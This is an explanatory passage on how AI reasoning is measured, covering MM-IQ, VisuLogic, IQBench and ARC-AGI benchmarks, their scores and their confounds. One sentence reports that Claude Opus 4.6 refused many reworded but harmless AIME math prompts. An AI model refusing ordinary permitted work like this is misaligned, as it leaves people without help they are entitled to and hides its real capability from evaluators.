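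Language models have become much better at counting, the skill at the center of the dispute. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3 percent of trials without reasoning and 99.3 percent with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. If poor counting held GPT-4 back on the shuffled alphabets, current models should do far better on them even without code.

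The most direct recent evidence on notation comes from *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. One version spelled each word backward, and another wrote the text in a grid whose lines alternated between left to right and right to left. Each prompt explained how to decode the text, just as the letter-string prompts had included the new alphabet. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the altered prompts, so its lower score does not show whether it could have solved them. Open-weight models did worse, losing up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average and all of it on some rewritings.

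By spring 2026, the strongest models could usually work through an unfamiliar notation if the prompt explained it and they could reason at length. For weaker models, a score on one version of a puzzle still poorly predicted the score on another.

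## MM-IQ, a picture-puzzle test for multimodal models

A solver given a matrix as text doesn't have to interpret a picture. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, can attempt the picture itself, as Raven's test takers did. MM-IQ, released in February 2025, is a large set of picture puzzles for such models. Its designers argued, much as Raven and Cattell did, that IQ tests keep people's language background, fluency and specialist knowledge out of the assessment to isolate abstraction and reasoning. They built MM-IQ because AI researchers had no systematic test that did this for multimodal models.

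### The puzzles

MM-IQ has 2,710 test items with four answer choices each, and a separate set of 4,776 training puzzles. The items come from China's civil service examination rather than a normed IQ test. The examination uses figure puzzles to select candidates for government jobs. The designers translated the prompts into English and sorted the puzzles into eight types.

One puzzle shows two boxes, each with three panels of overlapping shape outlines. The last panel of the second box is missing. The shapes follow no obvious rule, so the solver has to try counting features such as sides, enclosed areas or the points where lines cross. Counting crossings works because, in the first box, the numbers in the first two panels add up to the number in the third. If the two visible panels of the second box had two and four crossings, for example, the missing panel would need six. Only answer C has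 the right number of crossings.

One of the models chose D. It described the figures as gaining shapes from left to right and picked the choice that looked most complex. MM-IQ counts this as a failure of reasoning, because the model relied on a simple, superficial rule. But the response doesn't show whether the model could have counted the crossings correctly if it had tried.

### Results at release

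The designers tested seven models. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and saw no worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for two of the models.

| Type of puzzle | What the solver works with | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical operation | rules such as AND, OR and XOR | 61.4 | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | numbers of parts, such as crossings | 45.0 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
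| 2D geometry | properties of flat shapes | 60.1 | 26.6 | 28.3 |
| 3D geometry | solids | 47.5 | 24.4 | 27.6 |
| Visual instruction | marks that show where to look | 46.7 | 35.6 | 26.7 |
| Temporal movement | figures that move between panels | 55.6 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Spatial relationship | positions of parts | 36.6 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Concrete object | pictures of recognizable things | 65.8 | 42.1 | 50.0 |
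| **All puzzles** | | **51.27** | **27.49** | **26.87** |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, but random guessing would get 25 percent. To see how little the models achieved, suppose that a test taker either knows the answer or guesses among the four choices. If k is the share of answers the taker knows, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, people knew about 35 percent of the answers and Claude knew about 3 percent.

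Even that 3 percent may not come from reasoning. Luck alone probably doesn't explain it, because a random guesser's score over 2,710 items has a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points. But a model that favors certain letters can beat random guessing if some letters are correct more often than others. Ahrabian, Sourati and colleagues (2024) collected 175 puzzles from the same Chinese examination for *The Curious Case of Nonverbal Abstract Reasoning with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 31.4 percent, and none of the 22 open models they scored automatically did better.

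The lowest scores on MM-IQ are also hard to interpret. LLaVA-1.6-7B got 19.45 percent, worse than guessing. The scoring program searched each response for an answer letter and marked the response wrong if it found none, so a model could lose points for failing to state its choice clearly.

### Language, knowledge and practice

MM-IQ's designers acknowledge that its concrete-object puzzles may require some prior knowledge, since they show familiar things instead of abstract figures. GPT-4o and Claude both did best on these puzzles, as one would expect if knowledge helped. But the published percentages all fit a category of 38 items, of which GPT-4o got 19 right, so leaving these puzzles out would lower its overall score by only about 0.3 percentage points.

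The translated prompts probably matter little too, because they are short and most just ask which choice fits the pattern. They rely on the conventions of multiple-choice tests that Greenfield described, but models have presumably been trained on many multiple-choice questions, so these conventions are unlikely to have held them back.

Practice is a more serious problem for comparisons with people, because candidates for a government job have a strong reason to train for its entrance examination. Practice material is also plentiful. For a similar test, described in *VisuLogic*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5,000 puzzles with their answers from public websites. They sorted the puzzles by what the solver has to examine, such as the number of points, lines and angles, the symmetry of a shape, or whether its outline is open or closed. Someone who has learned to check these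 features in turn will soon try counting crossings, which a newcomer may never think to do. Sanghi's Perl program had the same kind of advantage.

The human average of 51.27 percent therefore depends on how much the takers had practiced as well as on how well they reasoned, and it can't be converted into an IQ because there is no norm sample. It is also not a low standard. Xu and colleagues gave 100 graduate students in science and engineering ten VisuLogic puzzles each, with two to five minutes per puzzle, and the students averaged 51.4 percent. The general public would probably do worse on puzzles like these. Many of MM-IQ's puzzles are too hard for most people, yet its designers interpreted the models' results as a failure to approximate fundamental human reasoning.

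### Misread pictures

Low scores are evidence of weak abstraction only if the models saw the figures correctly. Nobody could assume this about the first multimodal models, although Carpenter and colleagues could assume it about the students they tested.

MM-IQ examines this using 90 responses from each of three models. On average, 32.3 percent of the errors came from applying a wrong rule, usually one that was too simple. Others came from misreading the figures, which all three models did often on puzzles about logical operations, movement and spatial relationships. For two of the models, almost a third of the errors were wrong answers with no explanation, so their cause can't be determined. Even a full explanation can be ambiguous, because a model may use a vague rule about complexity only because it missed the crossings.

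Ahrabian and colleagues had tried to separate the two abilities a year earlier. Most of their experiments used IQ50, a set of 50 easier puzzles from the internet with six answer choices each. Twenty-five college-level participants, who solved ten puzzles each, averaged 95.9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4V chose the right answer on 36 percent of the puzzles. Three graduate students checked its explanations and found that it had reasoned soundly to the right answer on 26 percent of the puzzles and reached the right answer without sound reasoning on 10 percent. On another 16 percent, its reasoning was sound but its answer was wrong. Google's Gemini Pro Vision answered 26 percent of the puzzles correctly, but its reasoning was faulty on more than half of those.

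A formula with no reasoning at all did better than either model. It used an image-recognition network to turn each figure into a list of numbers, and then estimated the missing figure in a two-by-two grid as

bottom right = bottom left + top right − top left

Choosing the answer closest to this estimate solved 48 percent of IQ50. Like the majority vote on RAVEN's answer choices, the formula shows that a solver can get many items right without finding a rule. The formula did no better than chance on the puzzles from the Chinese examination.

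To test reasoning without vision, the researchers gave the models an expert's written description of each IQ50 puzzle. One description listed three cells that each held a yellow percentage sign, and a fourth that was missing. GPT-4V did well on these versions, Gemini was a distant second, and the open models did badly. To test vision without much reasoning, the researchers asked 20 questions about details of the figures, such as whether the arrows in one of the choices ran clockwise. GPT-4V did best again. In their explanations, the models usually recognized the shapes but often made mistakes about rotation, shading and orientation.

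So misreading the pictures was a large part of GPT-4V's problem, while the open models were weak at both interpreting images and reasoning. But the experiment probably overstates the importance of vision, because the expert's descriptions, like the text-based matrices, did some of the abstraction for the model.

Hints gave similar results. Telling the models to look for changes in color, orientation and shape made them worse, and so did a hint written for the particular puzzle. Correcting a model's most prominent error after it had answered, for instance by pointing out that one choice had no small circle inside it, improved performance by as much as 100 percent. But a correction also reveals that the first answer was wrong, so some of the improvement may not come from seeing the figure properly.

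### VisuLogic and IQBench

Xu and colleagues chose VisuLogic's 1,000 puzzles because they are hard to put into words. The researchers had noticed that multimodal models often solve other picture problems by converting the image into a text description and reasoning from that. To test this approach on VisuLogic, they had GPT-4o describe each puzzle and gave the descriptions to eight models that were text-only or restricted to text. These models scored between 22.8 and 28.0 percent, against 24.9 percent for random guessing.

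This confirms that VisuLogic has no easy shortcut through text, but it doesn't separate seeing from reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and solved only 26.3 percent of the puzzles, so its descriptions may have left out or distorted what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better with the images (24.8 percent) than with the descriptions (25.9 percent). When a model scores at chance either way, the comparison can't show which ability it lacks, because a serious weakness in either would be enough to produce those scores.

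Xu and colleagues trained one model on 4,296 similar puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Its score rose from 25.5 to 31.1 percent, higher than the score of any model without this training. The training did not change the architecture, so a low score before training doesn't show that the architecture can't learn to solve these puzzles. The gain also doesn't show that the model became better at abstraction in general, because the practice puzzles were so similar to the test.

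Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *IQBench*, took a different approach and scored the models' explanations separately from their answers. Their test has 500 questions in ten categories. All of them come with an image, but the categories include syllogisms and anagrams, so the test is far from language-free. The models did well on number series and badly on three-dimensional figures:

| Category | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
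|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | 66 | 82 | 88 | 94 |
| Figure series | 26 | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| 3D figures | 20 | 40 | 18 | 34 |
| Anagrams (five-letter set) | 6 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

Pham and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 61.5 percent for o4-mini, but its scores in the ten categories average 58.6, barely ahead of Gemini's 57.8.

They found that explanations often got higher marks than answers and suggested that models can reason well about a picture they have misread. In one example, o4-mini recognized that the figures were mirror images but picked the wrong answer. The marks are not reliable enough to be good evidence for this perceptual explanation. They came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, which compared each explanation with a reference solution but could not see the image. On the three-dimensional puzzles, it judged 82 percent of o4-mini's explanations correct, while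 three human experts who checked a sample accepted 20, 30 and 20 percent.

The automatic marker and the experts disagreed widely on three-dimensional figures, where seeing matters most, even though their averages across all ten categories were close, at 69.6 percent for the marker and 68 percent for the experts. Pham and colleagues took the close averages as support for automatic marking. But a marker that cannot see the picture can check only whether an explanation is coherent, not whether the picture contains the objects it describes.

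### How well newer models see

By late 2026, models could usually read simple pictures correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, some with images and some with only text. In one, the model has to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a prompt.

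Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. This is a particular problem for picture puzzles, because a model can reason at length about a figure and still be wrong about what is in it.

The 73 percent figure describes this collection of prompts, not AI errors in general. Kelly and colleagues selected prompts partly for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed them, and simple visual tasks often produce such surprises. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has a similar limitation. It classifies 53 percent of 8,573 failures by 24 models as perception, 41 percent as inferring something the picture does not show, and only 5 percent as reasoning. Its tasks concern things like scale, facing direction and hidden quantities, so they require much more perception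 than a typical matrix does. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 picture questions that people find easy.

Even rare misreadings can matter in a puzzle with many pictures. Suppose a puzzle has five figures and four answer choices, and a model reads each picture correctly 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it reads all nine correctly about 76 percent of the time (0.97⁹). At 90 percent per picture, this falls to 39 percent. Some misreadings would not affect the answer, but a model that reads single pictures fairly well could still fail many puzzles whose rules it could work out.

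Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 28 models in the University of Hong Kong's *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告* (an annual report on how well multimodal models understand images). They concluded that basic vision was now mature and that higher-order reasoning and aesthetic judgment distinguished the stronger models. This is compatible with vision causing many of the remaining mistakes, because if nearly all models interpret images correctly most of the time, vision will do little to separate good models from bad ones.

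Better vision does not remove the need for abstraction, either. Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, designed eight picture tasks modeled on human intelligence tests. People got 80 percent right, while the best models got less than 50 percent. The researchers attributed the models' errors to attending to the wrong parts of the picture, trouble manipulating images mentally, and a weak grasp of the concepts behind the figures. Weak vision and weak abstraction therefore probably both contribute to low scores on puzzles like MM-IQ's.

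### Scores since release

MM-IQ's designers later reported a best score of 33.17 percent, far below the human average. They also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on their practice puzzles, and it performed competitively with the leading models. Wizwand's *IQ-style Reasoning on MM-IQ*, a web page that collects published results, lists scores from January 2026, mostly for small models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The highest score on the mathematics puzzles was 29.1 percent, and the same model scored 23.5 percent on logical operations and 25 percent on 2D geometry.

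The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published MM-IQ scores. The small models' results are a poor guide to how they would score, because the leading models are much larger and have had far more training. It is therefore unknown whether the gap between models and people has closed on these puzzles. The results on *Mind's Eye* suggest that the gap had not closed on similar puzzles in spring 2026.

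The conclusion that the architectures of early 2025 lacked abstraction was too strong even at the time. The scores showed that seven models, as trained and prompted, could hardly solve the puzzles, but not how much of the failure came from misreading the figures, not knowing the puzzles' conventions or being unable to find rules.

A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret too. Anyone can download the test items from Hugging Face's *MM-IQ* page, and the original examination puzzles have been on the web for longer, so a new model may have been trained on many of them. A better experiment would use newly drawn puzzles, ask the model what each figure contains before asking for the answer, and then repeat the puzzle with any misreadings corrected. If the model still failed, misreading the figures alone would not explain the failure.

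## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, grid puzzles that assume only basic knowledge

Developers can download MM-IQ's items and train on thousands of puzzles like them. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a test meant to make this kind of preparation useless. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on grids of colored squares. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret. He also listed the prior knowledge a test-taker needs. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

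### Buying skill

Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill is easy to accept when they write the solution into a program, as Sanghi did. It is less obvious when they supply more training data, because the system does learn.

Chollet imagines a program with a table of situations and a good response to each. Faced with a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and gives the same response. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game, because some recorded situation would always be close enough, but it would still be useless at the next game.

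OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this in practice. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try. Chollet concludes that no skill demonstrates intelligence except learning a broad range of new tasks.

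### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The scope is the set of tasks the comparison covers. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of practice and feedback, with probability p(C). The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that learns the task half the time gets about half the credit.

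The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, the measure behind the C-test. They all refer to the shortest program that solves the task in new situations:

- Priors (P) are the share of that program that the system already contains before it starts practicing.
- Experience (E) is the relevant new information that practice supplies, divided by the length of the program. Information that the system has already absorbed doesn't count, but information that it has to meet three times before absorbing it counts three times.
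- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the program that is still missing when one has both the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice situations. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the practice also works on the test.

Suppose two systems learn a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both always reach the required skill, and ω × θ is 1.

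| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution already in the system | 200 bits | 600 bits |
| Priors, P | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Relevant information from practice | 400 bits, once | 200 bits, three times |
| Experience, E | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Still missing after priors and practice rule | 400 bits | 200 bits |
| Generalization difficulty, GD | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **GD / (P + E)** | **0.67** | **0.17** |

An ordinary test would give the two systems the same score, but by Chollet's formula A is four times as intelligent on this task. Prior knowledge lowers B's score in two ways, since it raises the denominator and leaves B less to work out. Under the formula, a system that started with the whole solution would score zero.

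An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved. It isn't calculated with this formula, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and nobody knows how much of a puzzle's solution a language model already contains. Chollet planned to design the test so that priors and experience would be roughly constant and differences in skill would reflect differences in efficiency. Cattell's formula similarly required background and familiarity with tests to cancel out.

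The competition's organizers later began reporting the cost of solving each puzzle as a rough measure of efficiency. But cost depends mostly on how much computing is used, and Chollet's paper treats computing efficiency as a separate quantity that the formula leaves out.

### Priors that the test declares

Every test assumes some knowledge. Chollet's complaint about IQ tests is that their designers never say exactly what they assume. For ARC he borrowed a list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from the start of life:

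- Objects: parts that touch or share a color belong together, objects continue to exist when something hides them, and they affect one another by contact.
- Agents and goals: some things act on purpose and take efficient routes. ARC grids are static, but people can interpret a pair of them as the beginning and end of a deliberate action, such as a line finding its way around obstacles.
- Number: counting, comparing, sorting, adding and subtracting, with quantities up to about ten.
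- Basic geometry: lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside something.

The list excludes words and pictures of real things, and also learned symbols such as arrows.

Chollet's claim for ARC, that test-takers need only the knowledge on this list, is more modest than Cattell's label "culture-free". Critics can check the claim by looking for a puzzle that requires other knowledge. They can also dispute the list itself, and Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate. His own account has shifted slightly. The 2019 paper describes the priors as close to innate, while *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says that children acquire them very early, typically before the age of four.

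At least one of ARC's assumptions is about tests rather than the world. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that ARC assumes test-takers will prefer a simple rule to a complicated one that fits the examples equally well. Greenfield would probably have called this a convention of testing.

Declaring the priors also limits which systems should be tested. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Language models know far more than the list contains, yet they became the most prominent systems tested on ARC. Their extra knowledge matters only where it is relevant to the task, because P counts nothing else. Knowing hundreds of other ARC puzzles might help a model with colored grids in a way that knowing the history of France does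 not.

### A grid task, step by step

An ARC task shows about three pairs of grids on average. In each pair, the same rule turns the input into the output. The test-taker then gets a new input and has to produce its output. The task below is a simplified variant of one that Beger and colleagues describe. Each number stands for a color, and 0 is an empty cell.

| Input 1 | Output 1 | Input 2 | Output 2 | Test input | Answer |
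|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 8 8 8 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 6 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 5 5 5 | 0 5 5 5 | 0 2 2 0 | 0 2 2 0 |
| 2 2 2 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 7 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

A person would first see three objects in each input, because touching cells of one color look like a single thing. In both examples, the object with one above it and one below stays where it was, and the other two disappear. The surviving object is the smallest in the first example and the largest in the second, and its color and row also differ, so none of these features can explain why it stays. The rule is therefore to remove the top and bottom objects, which leaves only the pair of 2s in the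 answer.

Real tasks are usually harder. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and the test-taker also has to work out the size of the output, which often differs from that of the input. Every cell must be right for an answer to count. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the current rules allow two.

The ARC-AGI puzzles have no answer choices, so the majority vote that solved RAVEN would not work on them. People construct their own answers, which also avoids Greenfield's objection to multiple-choice tests, though they still need to understand that the pairs are examples of one rule.

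### ARC compared with IQ tests

Chollet lists four differences between ARC and ordinary IQ tests. ARC leaves out crystallized abilities, and its evaluation tasks are new to developers as well as to their systems. These two differences answer his objections to giving machines human tests. ARC also has hundreds of distinct tasks with little overlap, while an IQ test reuses a few types of item. Finally, people made most of ARC's tasks by hand, unlike C-test items, because anyone who worked out how a generator operates could solve everything it produces.

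He was also frank about the weaknesses of the 2019 version:

- It did not measure how much generalization each task requires.
- Nobody had established its validity by checking whether scores predict anything outside the test.
- With only 1,000 tasks, some of them similar, it might have shortcuts that he had overlooked.
- Each task was simply right or wrong. He thought it would be better to let test-takers request new examples and to count how much feedback they needed.
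- The tasks might not capture Core Knowledge correctly.

Validity is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret a score as intelligence. Chollet expected a program with human-level scores to be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He based this partly on the finding that people's IQ scores predict their success in many tasks, which may not hold for programs. He called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them with the earlier hope that progress in chess would bring general abilities.

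Evidence about human performance was also limited. In 2019, Chollet's evidence that the tasks were feasible was that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each of them. Two people later scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks. But LeGris and colleagues, cited by Beger and colleagues, found that people averaged 64 percent on the somewhat easier public evaluation tasks. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore mean anything from 64 to 98 percent, depending on which people are used for comparison.

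### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Language models scored very low on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs an annual competition on the puzzles, gives 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. Programs that tried one candidate solution after another had reached up to 50 percent years earlier. Brute force could therefore solve about half of ARC-AGI-1, which was the kind of shortcut Chollet had worried about.

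Then, on December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | not stated |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | not stated |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 54% | not stated |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | $26 |
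| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |
| Dec 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | not stated |

Nobody outside ARC Prize sees the private tasks. The semi-private tasks are also unpublished, but testers have sent them to commercial models over the internet, so they could have leaked. The o3 costs are calculated from prices that ARC Prize revised in December 2025. At the higher setting, o3 generated 5.7 billion tokens for 100 tasks. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

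OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

ARC Prize predicted that o3 might score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score above 95 percent. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, with more complex rules than ARC-AGI-1. Between two and ten members of the public without special expertise or training tried each task, and ARC Prize kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved.

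This study shows that each task can be solved by at least some ordinary people. It is weaker evidence that the tasks are easy, because a task that only two out of ten people solved would have qualified. The figure "100 percent of tasks solved" also doesn't describe how any one person would score. The testers were there to check that the tasks could be solved and were not a norm sample.

NVARC won the 2025 competition, which ended in November, with a score of 24.03 percent. The team used test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on each new task's examples before answering. Commercial models scored higher but cost more. Poetiq's harness for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the model check and revise its solutions, raised the model's score by 23 percentage points at about 38 times the cost.

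A year later, four teams passed the competition's target of 85 percent on the private tasks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that ARC Prize announced the results on December 4 and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent. Faisal and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) both report that Chen's program ran offline, so it couldn't use a commercial model. Faisal gives no cost per task, but ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a limit of $50 for 120 tasks in these competitions. If that limit still applied, the average cost was at most 42 cents per task, less than a ten-thousandth of what o3 had cost for a similar score on easier puzzles.

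### Practice puzzles and overfitting

Chollet wanted a test "for which it is not possible to practice in advance". He recommended avoiding tasks that developers could generate in unlimited numbers, and he thought ARC's variety would make its tasks difficult to generate in this way.

Other researchers found ways to generate ARC puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) lists several generators. RE-ARC produces new examples for all 400 of the original training tasks. BARC uses language models to write new tasks based on descriptions of about 40 percent of the originals, though some of its tasks contain errors. The paper's own generator combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it can draw a box surrounded by markers, select whatever is inside the box, and turn it green. If it selects the objects above something instead, the task has a different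 rule. NVARC's winning entry relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, so ARC no longer limited a system's experience in the way Chollet had intended.

Training on generated puzzles does not guarantee a high score, however. Mondorf and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on such puzzles, and the networks averaged 17.6 and 7.4 percent on a new set. The best general model they tested scored 63.5 percent.

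General models may have been prepared differently, by learning about ARC in training. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its written reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and referred to magenta as 6. Those are ARC's standard color codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors, so the model had evidently already learned a good deal about ARC.

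Overfitting usually means that a system has learned its training examples in such detail that it does badly on new ones. Chollet and colleagues describe a different kind, which depends on knowledge and can raise scores on hidden tasks. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, a model that can reason and has seen many public puzzles can do well on the private ones without having seen any of them. The researchers believe this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether the models' developers intended it.

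The color codes are good evidence of exposure to ARC material, but they don't show how much the exposure helped, since knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the size of the effect. A direct test would need two otherwise identical models, one of them trained without any ARC material.

Some systems, such as CompressARC by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, avoid the problem by doing no training before the test. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts a new network with 76,000 adjustable numbers and looks for a compact description of that puzzle alone. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but CompressARC needed very little experience to reach them, so under Chollet's formula it might well rank above systems with much higher scores.

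In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built the priors into their program by hand, as Chollet had recommended. The program, which has no neural network, searches for short rules using pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge. It scored 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks at a cost of $0.000035 per task.

### Right answers from unintended rules

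Both examples in the worked puzzle above also fit a second rule, which is to keep the object with the highest color number (6 rather than 1 or 2, and 5 rather than 3 or 1). On the test input, this rule would keep the 8s and give the wrong answer. People looking at colored squares would never think of it, but a model that receives the grid as text could, because the text represents each color as a number.

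Beger and colleagues studied how often this happens using ConceptARC, a set of 480 deliberately simple puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked three reasoning models from 2025 for both the output grid and the rule in words. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or wrong. They also had rules from people who solved the puzzles as images.

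On a puzzle that required removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by color number, and removed the first two. Its rule fit every example but gave the wrong output. On another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the values that appeared least often and returned the second smallest. Its answer was right, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have wrongly concluded that it had used the intended concept.

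The best models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did. This comparison calls for caution, partly because the researchers had human rules only for correctly solved puzzles. The models' stated rules could also have been made up after the fact, but their output grids matched those rules in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers examined.

It is debatable whether an unintended rule shows poor abstraction. The order of the color numbers was a real pattern in the models' input, and Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect. GPT-4 and human test-takers had also found alternative rules in letter puzzles. But ARC is meant to compare test-takers who start with the same basic knowledge, and the text format gives models a cue that people don't have.

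Showing the models images would remove the cue, but in 2025 they could hardly do the puzzles that way:

| Percent of output grids correct | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | about 73 | not tested |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 did better when it could write Python programs to analyze the image. Yet a substantial share of the rules they stated for images were the intended ones, even when the output was wrong. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts on text puzzles and understated it on image puzzles. By late 2026 leading models read simple pictures much better, so these image scores are out of date. The ambiguity of text grids could still affect newer models, because it doesn't depend on how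 well they read images.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for unintended rules, by generating 1,600 new puzzles around the same 16 concepts. They gave each puzzle ten test inputs, since a rule that happens to work on one input will often fail on another. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models they tested, got 63.5 percent of the outputs right. It scored 83 percent on finding centers but only 33 percent on counting. Every model solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

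This gap arises partly because errors compound across the ten grids in each puzzle. A model that had the right rule for every puzzle but made an error on 5 percent of grids would complete only about 60 percent of the puzzles (0.95¹⁰). The best model completed fewer than 24 percent, so it either made errors much more often or often lacked a rule that worked for all ten grids. The study did not include the leading closed models.

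### The case for hidden tasks

Defenders of the scores can point out that familiarity with ARC is not enough, since GPT-4o scored only 5 percent even though the public puzzles had been online since 2019. ARC Prize explained this by comparing a language model to a store of small programs. GPT-4o could retrieve and apply a program it had learned, but each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so solving it requires combining several programs into a new one. In ARC Prize's view, o3 could do this by searching through possible lines of reasoning.

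Mondorf and colleagues' study of the models' internal activity gives this some support. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recoloring objects, produced similar activity even when their rules and layouts were quite different. A model that had only memorized individual puzzles would not be expected to show this pattern. The similarities were much less clear among puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's broader concepts, such as containment.

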